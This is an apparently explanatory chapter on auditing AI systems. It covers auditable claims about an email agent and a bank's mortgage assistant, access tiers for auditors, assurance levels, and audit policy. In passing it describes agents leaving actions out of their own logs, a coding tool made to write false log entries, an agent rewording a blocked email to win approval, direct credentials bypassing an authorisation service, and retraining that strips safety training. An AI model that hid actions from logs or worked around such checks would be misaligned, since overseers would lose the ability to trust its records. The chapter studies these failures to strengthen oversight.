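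Version numbers help only if providers use them consistently. In the 2025 index, at least six of the 13 companies had not disclosed how they number and withdraw model versions. A document can also become wrong without any new version if the provider changes its server software without notice.

### Documents written by an interested party

Developers have a commercial reason to publish good results. Three times as many companies in the index published capability tests as published risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that evidence of risk could expose a company to lawsuits. A document can also mislead without being false. The bank could truthfully announce that its assistant had passed all 300 test conversations, although none resembled the one on September 3.

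The law can deter some false statements. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to \$1 million per violation for large developers. It doesn't cover exaggerated claims that a system gives accurate mortgage advice, which fall under consumer and financial law.

A company can make its own statements easier to check by linking each one to a record. The bank might publish this about its August test:

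| Part of the statement | Published text |
|---|---|
| Result | No unaffordable recommendation in 300 test conversations on August 25, 2026 |
| System tested | Mortgage assistant with system prompt 14 and model "large-2026-06" |
| Coverage | Types of income and household included, with the number of conversations for each |
| Uncertainty | Compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1% in similar conversations |
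| Record | Test record 88, with its hash |

Members of the public couldn't open record 88, but they could see what the bank had tested and ask about customers it had left out. An auditor with access could confirm that the record still matched the published hash, so the bank couldn't quietly substitute a more favourable test.

### Secrets, attackers and tiers of access

A description of a filter can help customers judge a product, but it can also help attackers get around the filter. Detailed documents can also reveal trade secrets or personal information in the training data. Amironesei and Dunietz accept that openness conflicts with security and confidentiality and let each organisation decide how to balance them, which allows a secretive company to withhold a great deal.

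Some evidence suggests that companies could publish more without much danger. In the index, 8 of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosing this level of detail reduces security little or not at all.

SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. A developer that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore tell that information was removed, and an investigator may still be able to obtain it.

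Disclosure in tiers gives different readers different amounts of detail about the same thing. For the mortgage assistant, it could work like this:

| Part | Public | Independent auditor, in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Version number and a summary of the main instructions | Full text and earlier versions |
| Output filter | Customers on low incomes are referred to staff | The €2,500 limit, the code and the source of the income figure |
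| Tests | Results, coverage and known weaknesses | Every question, answer and tool call |
| Approval of changes | The job title of the person responsible | Names, dates and reasons |

The bank has a good reason to leave the exact income limit out of the public version, because some customers might overstate their income to avoid a referral. But it has no comparable reason to hide that the filter can fail when the assistant misreads an income.

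Tiers also make it possible to tell the public one thing and the auditor another. The bank should therefore give both versions the same identifier and keep them together, so the auditor can check whether the public summary fairly represents the confidential text.

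## How an outside reviewer tests a claim against records

An auditor with access to all of the bank's confidential records still can't check a public statement unless it is clear what would make the statement false. Zhao gives the example of a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends, and works out what a reviewer would need to confirm or refute the claim.

### Why the email claim is too vague

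The firm's agent summarises the documents in a folder and sends some of them by email to people outside the firm. On March 6, 2026, it sent an attachment to a press address after someone clicked a confirmation in its chat window. The firm's mail gateway logged the delivery, but the authorisation server, which issues permissions, had no permission on record for that email.

The firm could say that a person approved the email, because someone clicked, and a critic could object that nobody did, because the permission is missing. The claim doesn't define approval, so it can't settle the dispute. It also gives no period or policy version, so the firm could dismiss any counterexample as belonging to an older set-up. And if the click is recorded only in the agent's own log, there is no independent evidence that it happened.

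### Auditable claims and their three verdicts

A claim is auditable, in Zhao's definition, if the parties fix four things before the check:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the reviewer must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that turns the evidence into a verdict

A reviewer cannot test the claim "Our agent is safe" against logs because it doesn't specify a policy. Setting the policy beforehand also prevents the reviewer or the party making the claim from changing the test once the results are known.

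A reviewer can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records prove that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if every recorded action complied and there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the reviewer must name the missing record.

### The email case

Zhao made up the records in this case for teaching and ran no agent. The auditable version of the claim looks like this:

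| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every external email with an attachment needs a grant, meaning a permission from the authorisation server, that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses from March 1 to 31, 2026 |
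| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent), grant log (the authorisation server), delivery log (the mail gateway) |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts above; the gateway's log, if complete for March, is the evidence of coverage |

This claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient. Zhao defends batch approval because people asked to approve every action separately may click without thinking. The firm should publish the narrower claim too, or readers will take a verdict on P-7 as a verdict on every email.

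The reviewer then meets five states of evidence:

| Evidence | What the reviewer finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Settings only | The agent may email any domain, and its settings include an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| Three matching records, March 4 | The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15; recipient and hash agree in all three logs | This email complied |
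| A click but no grant, March 6 | The agent's log holds only the confirmation, and a complete grant log holds no matching grant | This email broke P-7; March claim contradicted |
| A lost log | The agent's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration | This email undecidable |
| A signed log that is one email short | The agent's log passes its integrity checks and lists three emails; the gateway lists four | Fourth email undecidable |

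The agent's settings can show what it was able to do, but not what it sent. The matching records for March 4 support the claim for one email, but they don't show whether it holds for the rest of the month.

The email to the press address contradicts the claim only if the grant log is complete for the whole period when someone could have approved the email. If the lost hour had fallen within that period, the missing grant might have been recorded then, and this verdict would be undecidable too. Even a firm verdict applies only to the policy, and doesn't show that the person who clicked didn't intend to send the email, or who is legally responsible.

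The reviewer should not report the email from the lost hour as a breach, since the grant may have existed, but should report the loss of the log as a separate failing. The agent may have sent the fourth email on the gateway's list by another route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway recorded which program sent each message, a reviewer could settle this in future.

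### Why the agent's log alone can't support the claim

Zhao's proof compares two possible versions of the same month. It relies on these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never invents any.
- Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorisation server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't change or forge their records.
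- An approval that an independent writer records under a signed-in account really came from the account's holder.
- A complete record holds every event of its kind in its period.

A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The proof then takes four steps:

1. In one possible March, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants, and logs both. The claim is true.
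2. In another possible March, the agent also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The claim is false.
3. A reviewer who has only the agent's log reads the same two entries in both cases, so the rule must return the same verdict.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second March and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule therefore has to return "undecidable".

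With the gateway's log, the reviewer can tell the two Marches apart, because the log would list *c* only in the second. That entry proves that the agent sent *c*, but the reviewer also needs the complete grant log to show that nobody had approved it.

The assumption that the audited party never invents log entries is generous, since Dai and colleagues easily made a coding tool write false ones. Dropping it would not make claims easier to support, because an agent that can invent entries as well as omit them has more ways to mislead. But it would weaken some contradictions. For example, the reviewer attributes the March 6 email to the agent partly because the agent's own log lists it, and that entry could then be false.

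### Three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent

The first condition is coverage, which means the reviewer needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded breach. This usually comes from a record that covers every relevant action and that the audited party doesn't write. In *Authority at Commit Time*, Salas (2026) tested this on a small scale with a service that was meant to authorise every action. When all actions went through the service, its 18 commands matched 18 external effects. Salas then used direct credentials to cause eight effects that bypassed the service. Comparison with an independent journal exposed all eight without falsely flagging any of the 18. The comparison couldn't undo the eight effects, and it would have missed any that the journal had not recorded.

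Records must also tie authorisation to the details of each action. Suppose the server recorded only that an employee allowed "an email to our lawyer". The entry would be the same whether the employee had approved the attached contract or the agent had picked the wrong file, so no sound rule could use it to support a claim that a person approved each attachment. Zhao notes that a click does not count as authorisation under a draft internet standard on agent permissions either, but the standard's minimum list of audit fields leaves out details such as the recipient.

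Finally, the reviewer has to test completeness separately, because an unaltered log can still be incomplete. The agent never submitted email *c*, so the hash chains, signatures and checkpoints would pass in both versions of March.

A claim can meet all three conditions and still lack support. For example, if the agent can reach the internet without using the gateway, the gateway's log may be accurate but omit some of the agent's internet traffic.

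### Why one exception is enough to refute a claim

A claim about every email is false if one email broke the policy, so the reviewer can reject it on the March 6 email alone. To support the claim, the reviewer has to account for every email, including any that might be missing from the agent's log. If a firm keeps poor records, the reviewer may therefore be able to disprove this kind of claim but can't support it.

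However, the evidence for the March 6 breach is a missing grant, and servers can lose records by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that OPA, a program many companies use to decide whether to permit requests, holds its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest events when space runs out. If the firm's grant log worked like this, an approved email could look like a breach. The reviewer should ask how the server handles overload before treating a missing grant as proof.

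### Whether a single action can be audited

The method builds on an earlier framework for judging one action at a time. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that a defensible verdict on an action needs five things: a usable record of the action, its context, a policy that software can check against the record, the chain of people and components responsible, and protection against later changes. Their "Auditability Card" asks about each of these and adds a question about missing logs. The bank might fill it in as follows, with invented answers:

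| Question | Mortgage assistant |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Calculator calls, recommendations and bookings, with inputs and results |
| Which phases does the record cover? | Search, filter verdicts, answer and staff review; not repeated attempts after an error |
| Which policies can software check? | Payments of at most 35% of income; referral of customers below €2,500 |
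| Who was responsible? | The manager who approved the system prompt and the staff who reviewed the case; nothing on changes by the model's provider |
| What protects the record? | A hash chain, with checkpoints that the supervisor holds |
| What happens if logs are missing? | Staff consult the gateway's log |

The second question matters because a final action can look compliant even when the steps before it were not. If the agent tried to send an email, was blocked, reworded the message and then got approval, a log of only the last step would not show whether the agent had worked around the policy.

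Nian and colleagues also prove that a policy is undecidable if it depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, however many events the log holds. For example, a bank that never stored its calculator's inputs could not check which income the calculator used, even with a million log entries.

The researchers have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system, so their evidence that such auditing is practical comes from separate tests of their own tools. One program, which checks an agent's actions before they happen, stopped all 48 attacks in a chosen set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action and produced signed, hash-chained records. Recovering information once logs are gone is much harder. Another tool hides statistical signals in an agent's text so that a reviewer can later tell which agent wrote it.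 When the researchers removed all the agents' names, it identified the right agent only 21% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the other methods they tested.

### A claim about the mortgage assistant that records can settle

The bank has stated that its assistant refers every customer below a certain income to a member of staff. An auditable version could be:

| Element | The bank's entry |
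|---|---|
| Policy and version | Referral rule, version 1: if customers give their own monthly take-home pay as less than €2,500 and the assistant recommends a mortgage, it must send the case to staff in the same conversation |
| Actions and period | All such recommendations from September 1 to 20, 2026 |
| Records and writers | Gateway log of questions and model replies (infrastructure team); log of referrals received (the branches' case system); assistant's log of answers as displayed (the assistant) |
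| Decision rule | Contradicted by one recommendation without a referral, if the case system's log is complete; supported if the gateway's log covers every conversation and each recommendation in scope has a referral; otherwise undecidable |

The September 3 conversation contradicts this claim. The customer reported take-home pay of €2,400, the assistant recommended a mortgage, and the branches received no referral.

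If the policy had instead referred to "the income used in the calculation", the conversation would have complied, because the assistant had used €4,200. The bank could then have published a true claim about its referrals even though the customers who most needed a referral didn't get one. A reviewer should therefore question the policy before testing compliance with it.

The bank also has to decide how to interpret incomes stated in ordinary language. Some customers will give a yearly salary or say "about two and a half thousand". The decision rule could require two people to read each such case separately and count it as undecidable if they disagree.

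### A claim that records can't settle

The claim "The assistant gives suitable advice" has no agreed test. Suitability depends on the customer's other debts, job security and plans, and much of this may never come up in the chat. Two experienced advisers could read the same complete log and disagree about whether the advice was suitable. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that software can check, and leave rules that depend on meaning as an open problem.

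The bank can replace the claim with one that a reviewer can settle from records, such as "No recommended payment exceeds 35% of the customer's own income." The September 3 recommendation contradicts this claim too, since €901 is about 37.5% of €2,400. But a mortgage with payments below that limit, such as 25% of income, could still be unsuitable for someone about to retire.

Another option is to claim that two independent advisers, using a published set of questions, rated at least 95% of a random sample suitable. A reviewer could use records to determine whether that happened. The finding would cover only the ratings, so a critic could still argue that the advisers had asked the wrong questions.

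### Claims that suppliers often make

Zhao applies the method to several other common claims, which a bank might meet when it buys a system:

| Supplier's claim | What would settle it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Matching versions of the model, tools and controls in the records of actual runs | Whether documentation of the model covers the system's controls |
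| "Every external action is logged" | Comparison in both directions with an independent record | Whether an action avoided every recorded route |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | A checkpoint that another party holds, and a second record to test completeness | Events that neither record covers; no log is tamper-proof |
| "Our evaluation shows that it works" | The tested version, results for each data source and comparison with a trivial method | Whether the result carries over to the buyer's own use |

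The last row matters because an average can make a product look better than it is. Zhao reran a benchmark for tools that detect when an agent has more permissions than it needs. One set of rules had an overall F1 score of 0.654. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and misses and false alarms both lower it. The rules' scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and flagging every agent would have scored 0.601 overall. A buyer who saw only the overall score would not know that results varied this much or that the rules barely beat flagging every agent.

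### What the method borrows from assurance

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner examines a statement so that other people can rely on it. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for engagements that don't concern past financial accounts. Before accepting the work, the practitioner must establish that the criteria are suitable and available to the report's readers, and must expect to be able to obtain the evidence. In an auditable claim, the policy provides the criteria and the named records provide the evidence. A practitioner would normally have to decline to examine the original email claim unless the firm defined approval.

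The reviewer also uses two tests from financial auditing, one for occurrence and one for completeness. ACCA, an accountancy body, explains that an auditor tests whether recorded sales occurred by tracing ledger entries back to invoices and orders. To test completeness, the auditor starts with customer orders and looks for them in the ledger. In the email case, the reviewer does both by tracing entries from the agent's log to the gateway's and from the gateway's log to the agent's.

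Zhao deliberately leaves out materiality, sampling and auditor independence. An error is material if it is important enough to affect the people who rely on the statement. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner can issue an unmodified conclusion despite a small error, a qualified conclusion that the statement holds "except for" a particular problem, or an adverse conclusion if the problem is serious and widespread. If missing evidence could matter, the practitioner qualifies the conclusion, declines to give one or withdraws. One unapproved email in thousands might therefore not change an assurance conclusion, although it contradicts the auditable claim. But if that email sent a confidential contract to a journalist, the practitioner could well consider it material on its own.

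ISAE 3000 also distinguishes two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner states that the claim is correct in all material respects. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest a material error. A limited assurance report can therefore appear to support an auditable claim when the evidence is insufficient to decide whether the claim is true.

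### How sampling changes the verdict

Suppose the agent sent 2,000 external emails with attachments in March and the reviewer checks 60 at random. If all 60 comply with P-7, the reviewer still cannot tell whether all 2,000 did. If exactly one of the 2,000 had broken P-7, the sample would have had only a 3% chance of including it.

A sample can support a weaker claim, such as that fewer than 5% of the emails broke the policy. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, calls such a limit the "tolerable rate of deviation". As with the assistant's clean test result, a sample without a breach gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate. For 60 emails the bound is just under 5%, which supports the claim. If one of the 60 broke the policy, the sample is too small, because a true rate of 5% would produce at most one breach about 19% of the time. With 100 emails, that chance falls to 3.7%, which is low enough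 to support the claim.

| Result | "Every email complied" | "Fewer than 5% broke the policy" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 checked, no breach | Undecidable | Supported |
| 60 checked, 1 breach | Contradicted | Undecidable |
| 100 checked, 1 breach | Contradicted | Supported |
| All 2,000 checked, no breach | Supported | Supported |

The weaker claim takes much less work to check, but it could be true even if 99 emails had gone out without approval. The firm should choose the limit before the check and explain why that many breaches would be acceptable.

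The reviewer must draw the sample from the gateway's log, as in the bank's live checks, because the agent's log may be incomplete. GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, likewise tells its auditors to test whether the set of items they will sample from is complete as part of defining that set.

A tolerance also makes missing records easier to handle. If the firm lost the grants for 10 of the 2,000 emails and the other 1,990 complied, the reviewer couldn't tell whether every email complied. But even if all 10 were breaches, the rate would be 0.5%, so the claim that allows a tolerance would still be supported. GAO reasons similarly when it treats untested amounts in accounts as entirely misstated and checks whether the total would matter.

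### Where the method could fail

Nobody has tested the method on a real organisation's claims. Zhao proposes planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting fields or whole logs and counting how often reviewers reach the right verdict. The test would also show how long a check takes and how often reviewers mistake a missing record for a breach.

The method depends on whoever keeps the second record being honest, and in the email case, the firm owns both the gateway and the authorisation server. Different teams run them, but the same management could pressure all of those teams. GAO's manual ranks evidence from independent third parties above evidence from inside the organisation. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that whoever receives an agent's action should sign a receipt for it. Even if every receipt is valid, some may be missing, because the operator of the log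 that stores them can withhold one. The paper suggests sending receipts to several independent logs, so that hiding a receipt would require all the operators to cooperate.

A false record can pass a format check. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records, each version containing one defect. An automatic format check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the rule, scope and limits of the decision were blank. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some said colleagues had changed the timing or content of records, or falsified them, in response to accountability requirements.

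The "undecidable" verdict may reward bad record-keeping, because a firm that expects the grant log to contradict its claim would be better off if the log disappeared. Reporting the loss separately helps only if the loss has consequences, so a regulator or customer could agree with the firm beforehand to treat missing records as a breach.

The reviewer also judges only what the policy covers. Under P-7, the agent could paste an entire confidential contract into the body of an email, and the check would miss it because there was no attachment. At the bank, the assistant could refer every low-income customer as the rule requires, and the reviewer would still find the claim supported even if the branches took six weeks to call back and the customers had lost the flats by then.

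## Access, independence and the auditor's report

An auditor needs access to the gateway's log and the branches' case system to check the bank's claim about referrals. Typing questions into the mortgage assistant isn't enough. An auditor who hopes to work for the bank again may also hesitate to publish a bad result. Readers of an audit therefore need to know what the auditor could see and who could influence the findings.

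### What auditors examine

A single model can serve thousands of products. Tests of the model can't show how each product works, and tests of one product reveal little about how carefully the provider developed the model. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, therefore propose three types of audit:

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Evidence it yields | Access needed | Main readers |
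|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The model provider's procedures and risk management | Design decisions, training and testing records, who is responsible for what | Facilities, documents and staff | The provider's directors; regulators and customers see parts |
| Model | The model, before anyone builds it into a product | Performance, robustness, truthfulness, resistance to leaking training data | Parameters and training data | The provider and companies that build on the model |
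| Application | One product's purpose and its effects on people | Whether the purpose is legal and suits the model; outputs for different users; harm after release | Often only queries and public documents | The public, at least in summary |

Each audit should use the results of the others. If a model audit found that the model sometimes confuses two people's incomes, an application auditor would check whether a bank using the model had allowed for this. A governance auditor would check whether the model's provider acts on complaints from companies like the bank.

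Mökander and colleagues exclude companies that build on models from the governance audits because there are too many such companies. That reason is weak for a bank, which already has internal auditors and a supervisor. The September 3 mistake was partly a governance failure, since the bank had approved version 14 of the system prompt after incomplete tests.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* describes an audit that a company's own staff carry out before release. At the bank, its five stages could work like this:

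1. Scoping. The auditors compare the assistant's intended use with the bank's principles and ask whom it could harm, such as customers who might borrow too much.
2. Mapping. They find out who built each part and interview those people. An engineer might mention a weakness in the output filter that no document records.
3. Collecting artifacts. They gather test records, model documentation and approvals, and note what is missing.
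4. Testing. They try to make the assistant fail and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They discuss the results with the engineers, agree on repairs and write a report.

Internal auditors can see almost everything and can stop a bad release, but the bank decides whether to show their report to anyone outside. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal audits alone too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

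### What each level of access lets an auditor conclude

| Access | A conclusion it could support | What the auditor still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | "The assistant recommended an unaffordable mortgage in 4 of 500 test conversations" | Why it did so, and whether untested questions cause worse failures |
| Internal records, such as code, prompts, logs and test results | "The filter relied on the same wrong income as the calculator" | Whether staff follow the documented procedures |
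| Model internals, including the ability to retrain a copy | "A little retraining removes the model's safeguards" | How the bank uses the model |
| Staff interviews | "Managers approve changes without opening the test results" | Whether people remember correctly and speak frankly |

These forms of access complement one another. An auditor can use interviews to decide which records to request, then check the records to see whether the interviews were accurate.

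*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because the answers are direct evidence of how that system behaves. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that queries alone aren't enough. They give several reasons:

- There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor chooses. Queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out.
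- The auditor can't study the parts separately. If an input filter blocks a question, nobody learns what the model would have answered.
- A company that knows the test questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw.
- Asking a model to explain its answer doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

An auditor with access to the parameters can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer, rather than guessing. The auditor can also retrain a copy to look for abilities that safety training has hidden and that queries to the original model might never reveal. Casper and colleagues cite research in which retraining on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

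Casper and colleagues argue less convincingly that auditors should look inside a model to prove that a fault is absent. Their example is an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. Showing that nothing in the model's internal calculations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence than any number of conversations. But a capable model probably does register a user's politics when the user mentions them, and this alone wouldn't show that they affect the answer. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remained an unsolved problem.

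An auditor of the mortgage assistant would probably find internal records, such as the stored calculator call, more useful than the model's parameters, which the bank doesn't hold.

### Companies' objections and ways to protect secrets

When the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They take the risk of leaks more seriously, since a stolen model could expose a developer's trade secrets and be misused, and they describe three kinds of protection against leaks.

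One technical approach is for the developer to keep the model on its own servers and let the auditor run analyses there through a special API. An auditor could also develop tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. The interface needs careful design because some intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters. Alternatively, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts can add confidentiality duties and penalties. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

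Auditors also want to keep their test questions secret. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip where a program can run without the machine's owner reading its data. It could let an auditor test a model without seeing its parameters or showing the developer the questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

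### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence their findings deserve on a scale of four levels. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Access and duration | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions and some internal information; usually a few weeks | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | \$300,000 to \$600,000 |
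| 2, moderate | Some model internals, extensive records and interviews; months | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | \$1 million or more |
| 3, high | Full access and continuous monitoring; years | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
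| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including of the hardware | The developer kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits.

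Their main reason for examining whole companies is that an accurate audit of one system can be misleading about the others. A developer may have a well-controlled public model and a riskier internal version with wider permissions. The bank could have the same problem on a smaller scale if an auditor tested the assistant in the app while branch staff used an older version.

An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when one of them changes. If the auditor examined version 14 of the system prompt, a rewritten prompt would have to be checked again, while findings about the bank's approval procedure might hold for a year.

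### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools must commission an annual independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators examined 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 of them and notices from 13.

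The researchers could not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law by publishing no audit, because employers need an audit only if they use software the law covers, and the law gives them considerable discretion to decide whether theirs counts. The share of covered employers that had published an audit could therefore be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used covered software, to 100%, if only the 18 did. The researchers call this "null compliance". Finding the actual share would require records of what software each employer uses and how it affects decisions.

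The published results are also hard to interpret. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 0.84. According to *local law 144 statistics*, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional sign of possible discrimination. Nearly all the audits in the study reported ratios above that threshold. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

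*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules let the auditor choose what access and evidence to use, so two audits that report the same ratio could be based on very different checks. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary from one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the published documents.

The state comptroller later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI has an interest in stricter enforcement because it produces about a fifth of the published audits. The comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk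 for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies where the city's consumer agency had found one problem, and made 13 recommendations.

The comptroller's figures show that the agency overlooked possible breaches that other officials could find. They don't establish that 17 breaches occurred, and 32 companies are too few to estimate how many employers in the city comply. A law could avoid part of the problem by making employers record why they consider a tool exempt. The EU's AI Act will require this of providers that claim an exemption from the high-risk class.

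### Who pays, who sets the scope and who can publish

Mökander and colleagues describe five possible kinds of auditor: a private firm that the company chooses and pays, a government agency, an industry body funded by its members, a non-profit and an international organisation. Private firms have a reason to develop better methods, but they need to stay on good terms with their clients.

A rule that payment can't depend on the result removes only the crudest conflict of interest. As Brundage and colleagues observe, an auditor may still expect that a critical report will cost it the next contract or its access to the company. They recommend several further safeguards:

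- Lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit.
- People wait for a period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.
- Auditors keep their audits separate from consulting work.
- No single client provides too much of an auditor's income.

Rules in other industries often limit the share of an auditor's annual fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. Auditors of frontier developers might struggle to meet this limit because there are so few potential clients, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that it may need to be higher. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that don't directly involve the audited company. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, and these organisations would benefit if more companies had to commission audits.

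A company can influence an audit's result without changing the auditor's fee, by restricting what the auditor may test. If a bank allowed tests of its AI assistant only on questions about fixed and variable rates, even an honest auditor could give the assistant a good report. Auditors therefore need the freedom to choose their methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. The bank should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but the final record should include its objections and the auditor's replies.

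Publication often depends on the company too. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence when outside assessments happen and what becomes public, and that some system cards don't name the evaluators. They suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

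Auditors also need oversight. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for financial auditors and inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, to make it harder for either industry to control the body.

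### The dispute over licensing evaluators

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require independent evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report imminent catastrophic risks to it within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the draft would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

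Anthropic's draft bill has no licensing requirement for evaluators, so they could certify themselves. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares it unfavourably with the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would set standards for evaluators, and objects that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set such standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

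That prediction is plausible, because the company being evaluated would be the customer and nobody could revoke a lenient evaluator's licence. However, demanding licence requirements could exclude some of the few people qualified to evaluate frontier models, or lock in methods that soon become outdated. These risks are reasons to design the licence carefully, for example with several grades and limited roles for people who don't yet have one, but they don't justify ruling out standards permanently, as the draft would.

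Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies", but after the criticism it promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, the wording that would override state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration known as the Paris Call. In it, developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way that fits existing practices. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) doesn't specify who decides when an evaluation is appropriate, who pays for it or what makes an evaluator qualified,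 so a developer could decline an evaluation without clearly breaking its promise.

Another, firmer passage commits the signatories to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with credible independent evaluation, but its effect depends on the authorities having such standards. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

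### What an auditor's report should contain

Readers can't interpret "we found no serious problems" unless they know where the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues would have the report give the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, and recommended fixes. The table applies this list to the bank's referral claim, with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Referral rule, version 1, for September 1 to 20, 2026 |
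| Versions | System prompt 14, eligibility rules 31, calculator 6, input filter 5, output filter 3; model "large-2026-06", as reported by its provider |
| Access received | Gateway log, branches' case system, assistant's log, test record 88, interviews with six employees |
| Access refused | The model's provider declined to share its records of server changes, citing trade secrets |
| Methods | Two people read each customer's stated income; a script matched recommendations with referrals |
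| Findings | Claim contradicted: 23 recommendations without the required referral |
| Undecided points | Nine conversations in which the readers disagreed about the income; whether the model changed before September 3 |
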